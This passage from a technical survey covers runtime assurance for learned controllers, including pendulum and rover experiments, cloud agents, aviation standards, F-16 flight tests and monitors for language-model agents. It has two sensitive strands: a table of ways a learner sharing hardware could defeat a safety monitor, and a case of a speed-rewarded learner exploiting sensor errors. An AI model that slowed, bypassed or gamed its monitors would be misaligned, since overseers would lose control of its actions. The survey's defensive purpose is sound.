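A model can be wrong in ways that simulation does not reveal. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, for example, strayed far from its path only on real hardware. The usual response is to prove safety for a whole range of plants, but this makes the safe set smaller, and someone still has to choose the range.

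Nesti and colleagues did this for their Furuta pendulum. They estimated the region of attraction of its backup controller, then simulated the pendulum from many points on the edge of that region while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent. The backup controller recovered the pendulum every time. As they acknowledge, sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee, and a worn motor might differ from the model by more than 5 per cent.

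Measurement errors shift the safe set in a similar way. In the scaled car example, where the wall is at position 0 and full braking is 1, a car at −8 can stop from a speed of 4. If the sensor reads −9, the monitor allows a speed of about 4.24, from which the car would stop 1 beyond the wall. An old reading has the same effect, because at a speed of 4, a position measured 0.25 seconds ago is wrong by 1.

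Bad measurements can also make the trusted core dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. They recommend a separate failure monitor that checks for missing signals and unreasonable values and stops the core from acting on them. On an F-16, the pilot is still in charge when the core is disabled. If a learner is flying, disabling the core leaves it unsupervised, so the aircraft also needs a backup that works without the failed sensor.

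A reading of −9 instead of −8 looks reasonable, so such checks would miss it. The designer can allow for small errors by subtracting the largest possible error from every measured distance. That maximum has to hold throughout the safe set, because the learner chooses where the plant goes. Suppose the sensor overestimates distances to shiny walls. The monitor then lets the car go faster near them, and a learner rewarded for speed may learn to take routes past them. A sensor that was accurate on average in earlier tests could then be wrong most of the time.

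### A core that is wrong or late

Simple software can contain mistakes too. For example, Hobbs and colleagues printed a switching condition with its inequality reversed. But engineers can check a small core exhaustively or prove it correct.

A correct decision can still come too late. If the brakes start 0.5 seconds late on a car moving at 4 units per second, the car stops 2 units farther on. Engineers can account for the longest possible delay when they define the safe set, but they first need to know how long it is, and it may be longer than any delay seen in testing.

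Practical designs sometimes leave out a step that the proof needs. On the pendulum, the monitor switches to the backup only after the measured state leaves the estimated region. A proof would require the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could take the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but left out the prediction because processing time was short and the estimated region was much smaller than the true one. They saw no failures in extensive experiments. This is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but its safety depends on a margin that nobody has measured.

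### Getting around the boundary

A learner that shares a computer with the monitor can delay the monitor without sending a bad command. Processor cores often share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When the learner's neural network runs, its weights can push the monitor's data out of the cache. The monitor must then fetch that data from main memory, where its requests wait behind the network's. If the monitor normally needs 0.5 milliseconds of a 2-millisecond cycle but takes 2.5 milliseconds under this load, it misses its deadline even though its code is unchanged.

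A learner can cause this delay without being hostile or making bad decisions. Engineers could, for example, install a larger network that drives better than the old one. The claim that a new learner needs no new proof therefore holds only if the learner's effects on both the computer and the plant are limited.

The table lists some of the shared resources and the protections that Nesti and colleagues use.

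| Shared resource | How a learner could defeat the check | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Overwrite the monitor's data | Separate memory for each part |
| Cache and memory traffic | Slow the monitor down | Separate parts of the cache and reserved memory bandwidth |
| Processor time | Keep the monitor from running | Separate processor cores |
| Sensors and motors | Disrupt measurements or send commands directly to the motors | Only the trusted part can reach the devices used for safety |
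| Messages | Alter the data that the trusted part sends | A separate buffer for each direction, with one part allowed to write |

Accelerators, such as graphics processors, need similar treatment. If the monitor uses the same accelerator as the network, it may have to wait for the network's calculation to finish. Nesti and colleagues avoided this problem because both their networks were small enough to run on ordinary processor cores. They plan to move larger networks onto programmable hardware on the same chip. On the pendulum, that hardware already reads the position sensors, so the designers would have to keep the two uses apart.

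### Two machines on one chip

Nesti and colleagues use a hypervisor called CLARE to keep their two virtual machines apart. On the pendulum, the trusted machine runs a small real-time operating system on one core. The other machine has three cores and runs Linux and a network with 769 adjustable parameters. They trained the network in simulation and then froze it.

Every 4 milliseconds, the trusted machine measures the pendulum's state, passes it to Linux, reads the network's reply and sends a command to the motor. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the pendulum is at its operating point and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The backup takes over if the index passes 1 or if Linux misses its deadline, and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. In one test, the network drove the pendulum towards instability after a strong push. The backup brought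 it back, and the network resumed control.

Late replies matter because the slowest reply measured used almost the entire cycle. Over 10,000 samples, the complete exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. A slightly slower reply would have caused a switch to the backup rather than a fall. The trusted machine's own steps, such as reading the sensors and calculating the index, took at most about 0.013 milliseconds altogether.

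The second test machine was a rover driving along a corridor about 20 metres long. Only its trusted part controls the motors and the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. A network in the other part proposes the speed and turning rate. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the trusted part limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it until a person allows it to continue.

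Nesti and colleagues first drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. They then threw a cardboard box in front of it, which triggered a stop within the 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's output so that the network could request 2 metres per second instead of 1. The speed limits took effect several times, and the rover finished the course without a collision. More than 99 per cent of messages made the round trip between the two parts in 0.01 milliseconds or less.

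These tests are good evidence for the command check but weak evidence for the isolation, because the Linux side never flooded the shared memory or tried to break out of its virtual machine. The attack only changed the size of the network's commands. Three of the paper's seven authors disclose a financial interest in CLARE's maker, so an independent test under heavy load would be especially useful.

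The rover's safety is also not guaranteed for every possible learner. Its side safety zones are deliberately small because larger ones would have caused too many stops in a two-metre-wide corridor. Nesti and colleagues justify the small zones by noting that the network's last layer limits speed to 1 metre per second. The simulated attack broke that assumption. The rover still avoided a collision, but one successful run is much weaker evidence than a proof. Engineers who installed a faster network would have to check the zones again.

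The rover's trusted part also runs Linux, in a reduced form, along with a large package of robotics software. Nesti and colleagues report that this package sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The pendulum's trusted core is much easier to verify. In both systems the trusted core includes the hypervisor, since an error in it could remove the isolation. Nesti and colleagues cite earlier work that used seL4, a formally verified system, to separate trusted and untrusted software on drones.

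### Learning agents on cloud servers

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft framework that separates learning from control in agents, the small programs that manage each cloud server. Mistakes there usually waste power or slow a customer's program. One agent uses reinforcement learning to choose a processor speed every second. It keeps learning while in use and tries random speeds 10 per cent of the time. Another predicts how many processor cores a customer will need and lends the idle ones to other programs.

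SOL runs each agent as two loops. The model loop collects data, updates the model and produces predictions, each with an expiry time. The actuator loop changes the server's settings. If the speed agent's actuator loop receives no valid prediction for five seconds, it returns the processor to its normal speed. Developers must also write checks for bad data, poor predictions and signs of harm to customers. A separate clean-up function stops the agent and restores the normal settings, even after a crash.

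Wang and colleagues tested the safeguards by introducing faults.

| Fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed model always chooses the maximum while a program waits for a disk | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Speed model stalls for 30 seconds just as a program becomes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| 5% of the speed agent's readings are impossible values | 17% lower performance | No loss |
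| Core-lending agent learns from periods when the customer has no spare cores | Slowest responses take up to 40% longer | Well under 10% longer |

The second row is direct evidence for keeping the loops apart and letting predictions expire. But the isolation is weaker than on the pendulum. Both loops run in the same process, so a memory error in the model could also crash the actuator. The whole agent has a lower priority than customers' programs, so a busy server may also delay the actuator. The 30-second test delayed only the model, so it did not check this case.

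The safeguards also rely on indirect measurements. The speed agent cannot measure how quickly a customer's program responds, so it uses counts of processor instructions and idle cycles instead. SOL has no proven limit on the harm a fault can cause. That is acceptable when a fault wastes power for a few seconds and an engineer can run the clean-up function, but a vehicle could crash in that time.

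### When a new component needs no new proof

Engineers replace learned components in many kinds of software, not just controllers. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys algorithms that use predictions which may be wrong. It concludes that a theorem still holds when a new model replaces the old one only if the theorem covers every possible model output or the new model meets all of the theorem's assumptions.

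A learned index, which predicts where a record lies in a sorted list, is an example of the second case. Suppose the list has a million records and engineers have certified that the prediction is never off by more than 100 places. The program then has to search only 201 places, which takes about 8 comparisons instead of 20. If a new model is sometimes off by 500 places, the program can miss records that are in the list, so it needs either a new certified limit or a fallback that searches the whole list.

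The same test separates designs for controlling a plant.

| Design | What the proof requires of the learned part | What a replacement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rule for the car | Nothing about its commands | No new proof |
| Small-gain limit on a learned correction | Its gain stays below the limit | Evidence that the new gain is low enough, or software that enforces the limit |
| AC-RL | Its policy keeps the simulated reference system bounded | A new analysis of the reference system |
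| Synergistic Simplex | Its lane information is correct | New tests of the lane detection |

Even if every component has a guarantee, the whole system may not. Suppose one program chooses the order in which a warehouse robot collects goods, and another finds a route at most twice as long as the shortest one for that order. If the first program picks an order whose shortest route is five times as long as necessary, the robot could travel up to ten times as far as necessary, even though the second program meets its guarantee. Zhao and colleagues show that bounding the final result requires a limit on how much each stage can worsen the next stage's best possible result, which the separate guarantees do not provide.

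### Contracts between components

An interface contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must deliver. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis et al., 2021) uses such contracts to combine learned policies that each cross one room of a simulated labyrinth. Each contract specifies the states in which a policy may start, the states in which it must finish, a time limit and a minimum probability of success. The finishing states for one room must be valid starting states for the next.

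If every policy meets its contract, the combination provably meets the requirement for the whole labyrinth. For a route through three rooms, a success probability of 98.4 per cent in each room meets an overall requirement of 95 per cent, because 0.984³ is about 0.953. Engineers can retrain the policy for one room without changing the others, as long as it still meets its contract.

Neary and colleagues estimate success probabilities from test runs. It would take about 190 consecutive successful runs to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a policy succeeds at least 98.4 per cent of the time from one starting state, and the contract requires that probability from every permitted starting state. Engineers can rely on the theorem instead of writing a new proof for the labyrinth, but they still have to test each new policy thoroughly.

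A contract also has to cover what the data means, not just its format. Suppose a vision network reports each object's type and a confidence score, and a car slows down whenever the score is below 0.8. When the old network reported 0.9, it was right 90 per cent of the time. A new network uses the same format but is right only 70 per cent of the time at that score. The car's software accepts the new data without an error, and the car slows down too seldom.

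In *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler proposes contracts that also cover such assumptions. Each contract would include the data format, a numbered version of the rules for using the data, a run-time monitor and a record of decisions. After a change, engineers could repeat only the affected tests if the other assumptions still held. A monitor can check the age of a measurement immediately, but checking the accuracy of confidence scores requires many examples with known answers. Schuler has not yet built or evaluated the system.

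### A drone swarm with 22 contracts

*Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, 2026) makes the most ambitious use of contracts here. Its design combines three kinds of learning. Each drone adjusts its own network in flight, groups learn to coordinate by reinforcement learning, and a third level adapts the swarm's strategy using a simulation. The main theorem guarantees several properties of the swarm, including safety and a fair division of tasks, if all 22 contracts hold.

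Four of the contracts are meant to provide safety:

- The software considers safety actions before mission actions.
- An emergency signal interrupts the mission within one cycle.
- The coordination policy cannot choose actions marked as unsafe.
- Learning in flight cannot change the connections in a drone's network that produce safety responses.

This division is sensible because safety doesn't depend on the other 18 contracts, and engineers can check some of the four by inspecting the software. But Bychkov goes too far in calling the safety guarantee unconditional. It depends on someone marking the right actions as unsafe, on sensors that trigger the emergency signal, and on a response that works in time. The software that handles emergencies belongs to a level with a cycle of 0.1 to 1 second, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 to 15 metres in that time. The safety argument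 doesn't include a braking distance or a safe set.

Freezing the safety connections may not preserve the safety response either. Suppose a drone's turning signal is the obstacle signal plus *w* times a camera signal, and the drone turns away from the obstacle when this sum is positive. The obstacle signal's weight is frozen at 1, but learning can change *w*. If the obstacle and camera signals are both 1 and *w* falls from 0 to −2, the turning signal changes from 1 to −1, and the drone turns towards the obstacle. To prevent this, the safety response would need a separate path to the motors or priority over the learned part.

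Several of the other contracts assume results that engineers would want the theorem to establish. One requires that the average number of adaptation steps the swarm needs not increase from one new situation to the next. Bychkov's argument for it assumes a mathematically simple learning problem, and Bychkov acknowledges that real missions may not fit this assumption. Another contract limits how far the coordination policy can change in one update. Bychkov proposes verifying this limit by inspecting a setting of the training algorithm, PPO, but that setting removes the incentive for larger changes without preventing them.

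Bychkov reports no simulations or flights, but plans simulations and then flights with 10 to 30 drones. The contracts are a useful list of things to test, but for now the theorem is weak evidence that such a swarm would be safe.

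## Aviation standards and flight tests

Aviation is a good test case for runtime assurance because it has formal standards, regulators that must approve new designs, and years of flight experience. It also needs the method in practice, since the usual way of approving flight software does not work for a neural network.

### Why software certification does not fit a network

A manufacturer that follows DO-178C, the usual standard for software in civil aircraft, has to show that its software meets its requirements and does nothing else. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Suppose an altitude-hold program contains a forgotten branch that cuts the engine when a certain switch is on. No requirement mentions the branch, so no test runs it, and the coverage measurement shows it as unexecuted code.

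*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that engineers cannot trace any of a learned component's source code to a requirement, and that structural coverage does not reveal unwanted behaviour. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever its input, so a single test can execute all of its code and reach 100 per cent coverage, even if the next input would produce a dangerous command. The fault is in the values of the weights, so there is no unexecuted code to reveal it.

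Regulators accept that machine learning poses a problem for certification. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that breaking requirements down into smaller ones may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

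### A standard for the boundary

The current version of ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. It applies to any "complex function" that engineers cannot assure in the ordinary way, including neural networks and commercial software written for other purposes.

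In ASTM's design, a safety monitor checks the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is working incorrectly or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. This is the same switching rule as in Simplex. The monitor and the other assurance components must meet ASTM's design-assurance requirements, so engineers still do the conventional assurance work, but on a trusted core they can trace and test instead of on the network.

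The first version of the standard, from October 2017, grew out of work at NASA on surrounding an untrusted system with a deterministic safety net. Cofer says the intended benefit is that a manufacturer can keep improving the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle. That depends on the FAA agreeing that monitors built to the standard are sufficient, which Cofer presents as a goal.

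In Cofer's own demonstration, a network uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, and the steering relies on that estimate. Three monitors make the same estimate from satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. Software selects the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence, predicts where the aircraft would stop, and commands it to continue, slow down or halt.

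Ordering the aircraft to slow down reduces needless stops on a runway. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates. To provoke errors, Cofer's team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The presentation illustrates the design but gives no intervention rates, so it doesn't measure how well the design works.

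Cofer also asks whether the monitor and backup will be easier to verify than the network. They probably are for taxiing, because conventional sensors can locate the aircraft and the backup only has to brake. But an aircraft in the air cannot stop, and engineers may have no simple program to check the network's answer for some tasks, such as recognising an unexpected object in a camera image.

### What regulators now accept

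Europe is drafting rules for frozen networks. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later. The draft guidance of June 2026 includes reinforcement learning. It also covers what EASA calls "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent during the operation. A monitor on such an aircraft might have no one in the cockpit to hand control to.

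Learning in service has no comparable route to approval, and the FAA's roadmap leaves it to research. In its September 2026 paper, EASA asks applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment, and how they will manage changes. The paper sets no rule for a component that changes its own weights in flight.

A manufacturer could argue that a proof about the boundary covers such a component too, but a regulator would have to accept each of the proof's premises for that aircraft.

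### Auto GCAS

The strongest operational evidence for a runtime boundary comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing in September 2014. It predicts crashes by monitoring the terrain and the aircraft's path.

The right moment to start a recovery depends on the dive as well as the altitude. Suppose a jet flying at 800 feet per second takes one second to roll level, then pulls up along a circle with a radius of 5,000 feet. From a 30-degree dive, it loses about 400 feet during the roll and 670 feet during the pull-up. From a 60-degree dive, it loses about 690 feet and 2,500 feet. A fixed limit of 3,200 feet above the ground would be just enough for the steeper dive, but it would make low flying impossible. A system that calculates the height each recovery needs can wait until about 1,100 feet in the shallower dive and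 doesn't need to act at all in level flight.

Waiting this long serves the U.S. Air Force requirement that the system not interfere needlessly with pilots, who can also override it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a cockpit warning sounded and the instructor called three times over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of that descent, the aircraft would have covered 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

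*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. AFRL attributes three-quarters of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The system has also been on the F-35 since 2019.

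Both organisations that report these numbers helped create the system. They count rescues, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. Even so, a dozen rescues in ordinary service are much better evidence than a simulation, because the sensors, terrain data and aircraft were all real.

The untrusted controller was a human pilot in every case, so the record supports the boundary but provides no evidence about learning. Pilots rarely need Auto GCAS and do not train by testing how late it will act. A learning controller rewarded for flying low might approach the limit on every flight, and so encounter errors in the terrain map far more often.

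### Neural networks in control of a fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. In December 2022, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it to fly AI agents from its Air Combat Evolution programme on a full-scale fighter for the first time. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations supplied agents, which flew against simulated opponents. The team had no major problems, but the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations. Defense Daily's *AFMC Heralds Advanced Fighter Maneuver Testing of X-62A VISTA Drone* reports a total of 12 AI flights in 16 days.

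The first dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16 followed in September 2023. The Air Force's announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second.

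The agents flew with several safeguards. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives the limits at which the crews had to break off a fight. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes the automatic "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and which the school left unchanged for the AI flights.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
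| Rules of the test | Below 10,000 feet, or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft | The crews stop the engagement |
| Safety trips | The aircraft approaches any of more than 200 limits | The system disengages the agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | The pilot judges that something is wrong | The pilot disengages the agent |

The trips also keep experiments within a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle. This leaves the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft after a violation (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*). The arrangement is a latched Simplex monitor with a human as the final backup controller.

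This separation also explains how the software could change so quickly. The USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, an older set of slides, classes the computers that run experimental software as not critical to flight safety, and says that engineers can reprogram them and be ready to fly in under an hour. A bug in that software could spoil a test, but the separate trips and the ordinary F-16 controls would still be there. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that all the flights counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

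In the flights leading up to the dogfights, two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and switched between agents to compare them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The agents may still have reached a limit, because the automatic trips are separate from the switch and the announcement does not give the number of trips. Shield AI describes its aim as "near-zero safety violations".

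Developers trained the agents in simulation between flights, running what DARPA's programme manager called "billions" of trials, then loaded them from laptops beside the aircraft or sometimes after take-off. When pilots complained that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, engineers added a limit on closing speed to its training and flew the new version later. None of these accounts mentions an agent that updated its own network in the air. The flights are therefore evidence about agents that engineers replaced often but that did not learn in flight. Frequent replacement is a demanding test of the boundary between learned and stability-critical components, but it does not test learning in service.

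There were also only 21 flights. Even if all of them had used the same agent in comparable conditions without a takeover, the true rate of takeovers could still be as high as 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. The agents kept changing, so even that calculation overstates the strength of the evidence. Engineers chose the conditions, built up from defensive manoeuvres to head-on attacks, and flew only agents that had passed tests in simulation. The outcomes of the dogfights are classified, so outsiders cannot compare how well the agents fought with how often they came near a limit. The tests show that a boundary can make it practical to fly unproven networks, but the failure rate remains unknown.

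### A safety filter on the same aircraft

The safety trips take control away completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a gentler boundary on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. It then sends the aircraft

(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command, where λ = exp(−β*h*).

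If β is 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control when *h* is 3, 37 per cent when *h* is 1, and full control when *h* reaches 0. As in AutoSafe, the backup acts alone at the edge of the safe set, which is enough to prove that the modelled aircraft stays inside. The method also avoids calculating how *h* varies with each of the model's eight state variables, which would be slow.

A human pilot flew all 14 test points and tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In others, it also had to stay on one side of an invisible fence, and the pilot repeatedly banked towards it. The aircraft never crossed the fence or an altitude limit.

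The aircraft exceeded a limit on load factor, the force on the aircraft and pilot as a multiple of gravity. The guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured value rose above that by a fraction of a g. The model treats the aircraft's response as a simple lag that cannot overshoot, but the real response is more complicated. Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate and call the excess minor. That is fair if the limit is for the pilot's comfort, but if the wing would fail at the limit, an engineer would need a margin or a better model.

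The pilot and the backup also worked against each other. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, λ rose and fell and the aircraft bobbed gently. Giving the backup more authority would reduce this oscillation, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits. A learner in the pilot's place might encounter the same problem.

### Flights since the dogfights

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A tests had left out: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air combat. The Air Force has since tested an agent with a real sensor. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the agent used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet, completing 27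 intercepts in eight flights. Integrating the agents and testing them on the ground took three months, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Army Recognition reports that earlier in the year the company had announced flights in which another agent, also trained in simulation, practised evading missiles.

Live sensors make the learning agent's task more realistic, but a separation check that relied on the same infrared data could fail at the same time as the agent.

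A companion project tested the boundary more directly by running another organisation's agent on the X-62A to evaluate updated safety constraints, which are meant to stop autonomous software from exceeding operator-set limits. DefenseScoop gives no results for these constraints. Data on how often the agent reached the limits, and by how much it exceeded them, would be more informative about separation than the number of successful intercepts.

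### Adaptive controllers inside the loop

The X-15 rocket plane shows what can happen when the adapting part of a system is itself responsible for stability. On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The plane's controller adjusted its own gain, the strength of its response to an error, by raising it until a slight oscillation appeared, which indicated that the gain was about as high as the aircraft could tolerate.

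Adjusting the gain in flight suited the X-15, which flew in both very thin and dense air, because control surfaces have more effect in dense air and need a lower gain. During the accident flight, the aircraft entered a spin at high altitude and recovered. It then began a severe pitch oscillation, and the controller failed to lower its gain as the air thickened. The adaptation was only part of the cause. An electrical disturbance had already degraded the controls, and the accident board concluded that the pilot, Adams, had probably misread an instrument before the spin. But the adaptation rule acted directly on the loop that kept the aircraft steady, so its failure removed the stability that Adams needed to regain control.

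NASA later tested a neural network that did learn in flight, on a modified F-15. The network added corrections to a conventional controller, much like the residual learners described earlier. In one series of tests, engineers simulated a failure by locking one horizontal tail surface. Learning generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but it also produced a tendency towards roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other while the pilot and the network were both adapting.

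*Preliminary Evaluation of the SAFE-Cue Warning Display for Loss of Control Mitigation* describes a system meant to limit this interaction by weakening the pilot's commands when an oscillation is likely. The system also pushes back through the control stick to signal that it is active.

Another approach is to restrict the adaptation. For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA designed a controller that adapts only when needed. It responds more strongly if the rocket fails to hold its direction, and more weakly if its commands start to make the rocket's structure vibrate. The second rule addresses the kind of danger that the X-15's controller handled badly. In 2013, NASA ran a prototype of the rocket's flight software on an F/A-18 fighter, because only the adaptive part of the autopilot had never flown.

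## Applying the idea to general-purpose AI

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and an agent is a program that lets such a model act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The language model is the learner, and the plant is everything its actions can affect, including computers, bank accounts and people. The safety proofs for cars and aircraft used a model of the plant, a safe set and a backup action. An agent working on a computer has fairly good counterparts to all three, but an agent dealing with people has almost none.

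| Part of the proof | Car approaching a wall | Agent acting on a computer | Agent dealing with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant model | Equations of motion | Exact rules for files, permissions and payments | No reliable model |
| Safe set | States from which the car can stop in time | States within set permissions and limits | No agreed formula |
| Backup action | Full braking | Refuse a request or undo a transaction | Send nothing more |

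Stability carries over even less well than safety, because a general-purpose agent has no single operating point to return to.

### Where a safe set exists

Suppose an agent has spent £800 of its £1,000 budget for supplies and now proposes a service that costs £50 a month for at least five months. A monitor that compares only the money spent so far with the limit would approve the service. The fifth payment would take the total to £1,050, even if the monitor blocked every later purchase.

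The safe set therefore has to include future charges that nobody can cancel, which play the same part as the car's stopping distance. With that correction, the proof works for any agent whose purchases all go through the monitor.

Engineers can also prove that a program never writes outside one folder, because an operating system's rules are exact. But this restriction covers only where a coding agent writes. The agent could still put a dangerous bug into a file it has permission to edit.

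Refusing a request is not always a safe backup. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving a customer database, each location may end up with half the records. Database software handles this with transactions, which keep the old version until the new one is complete. Before an agent starts other kinds of tasks, engineers would have to design a safe way to stop it partway through.

### A dive and a sent message

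If Auto GCAS starts recovering an F-16 from a dive in time, the aircraft levels off and can climb back to its earlier altitude, so the dive does no lasting damage. By contrast, once someone has read an email that reveals a patient's diagnosis, no later command can restore the earlier state, because deleting the email does not remove the reader's knowledge.

The monitor therefore has to act before the message is sent. Holding each message for ten minutes would provide some time, much as braking distance does for a car, but the monitor would still have to recognise the harmful message. The difficult step here is judging what a message means to its reader, which cannot be calculated from equations the way a car's motion can.

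A second learned model can make this judgement, but it will make mistakes. If an agent sends a million messages, one in a thousand is harmful, and the second model catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones, ten harmful messages still go out. Retraining the agent may raise that number, because the agent may then produce more harmful messages, or kinds that the second model misses more often. The check is useful, but unlike the car's braking rule, it offers no guarantee that still holds after the agent is retrained.

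Developers already treat reversible and irreversible harms separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a different argument for each kind of threat from the company's internal use of its models.

### Removable adapters

Engineers can undo an agent's training if they plan for it, even if they can't undo its actions. Ordinary fine-tuning overwrites a model's weights. If a weight changes from 3.0 to 3.4, someone who has only the new model cannot tell what the old value was.

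An adapter avoids this by putting the new training into a small module attached to a frozen model. In the common low-rank version, known as LoRA, a layer that used to multiply its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* now calculates

output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*).

Training changes only *A* and *B*. If *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights. With 8 rows in *A* and 8 columns in *B*, the adapter contains 32,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original output, *Wx*.

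The design resembles a residual learner, but a frozen language model has no proof of stability, unlike the base controller in a safe design. The formula also does not limit how far the correction can change the model's behaviour.

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, calls training of this kind reversible behavioural learning. The experiments used Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Konduru ran a fixed set of prompts through each original model, the adapted model and the model after an attempt to restore it, then compared the probabilities that they gave to possible outputs. The measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the probabilities are identical. A recoverability factor summarises the result:

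1 − (divergence after restoration) / (divergence while adapted).

If adaptation causes a divergence of 8 and restoration reduces it to 2, the factor is 0.75.

Removing the module reduced the divergence to less than one in a million, which gives a factor of 1. With partial removal, the divergence varied between about 0.002 and 18.6 at low elimination rates and vanished only when the rate reached 0.6, rather than falling gradually. When Konduru altered the models' own weights instead, the difference persisted.

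| Size of the change to the weights | Remaining divergence, 1.5 billion weights | Remaining divergence, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 0.05 | 14.7 | 15.6 |

This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the adapter method keeps the original weights in the frozen model, while the altered models had no access to a saved copy. Loading such a copy would also give a factor of 1, and for the larger model it would need only about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Konduru also reports inconsistent results for the altered models, with a recoverability of zero in one comparison and 10 to 40 per cent in another. The second comparison includes a 7-billion-weight model that is missing from the description of the experiments.

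The formula therefore supports adapters more strongly than these measurements do. Adapters are useful in practice because engineers can store, inspect and remove a small module without replacing the whole model.

Konduru states that reversibility does not make a module's behaviour correct or harmless while it is active. If an adapter led an agent to send out confidential files, unloading the adapter would not bring them back. Konduru also leaves open what happens when several modules are active together, or after long periods of reinforcement learning.

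Removing an adapter can make a system less safe. If engineers used the adapter to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then without the adapter, the model would answer them. The frozen model can serve as a fallback only if someone has shown separately that it is safe enough to use.

### Requiring a proof before the system acts

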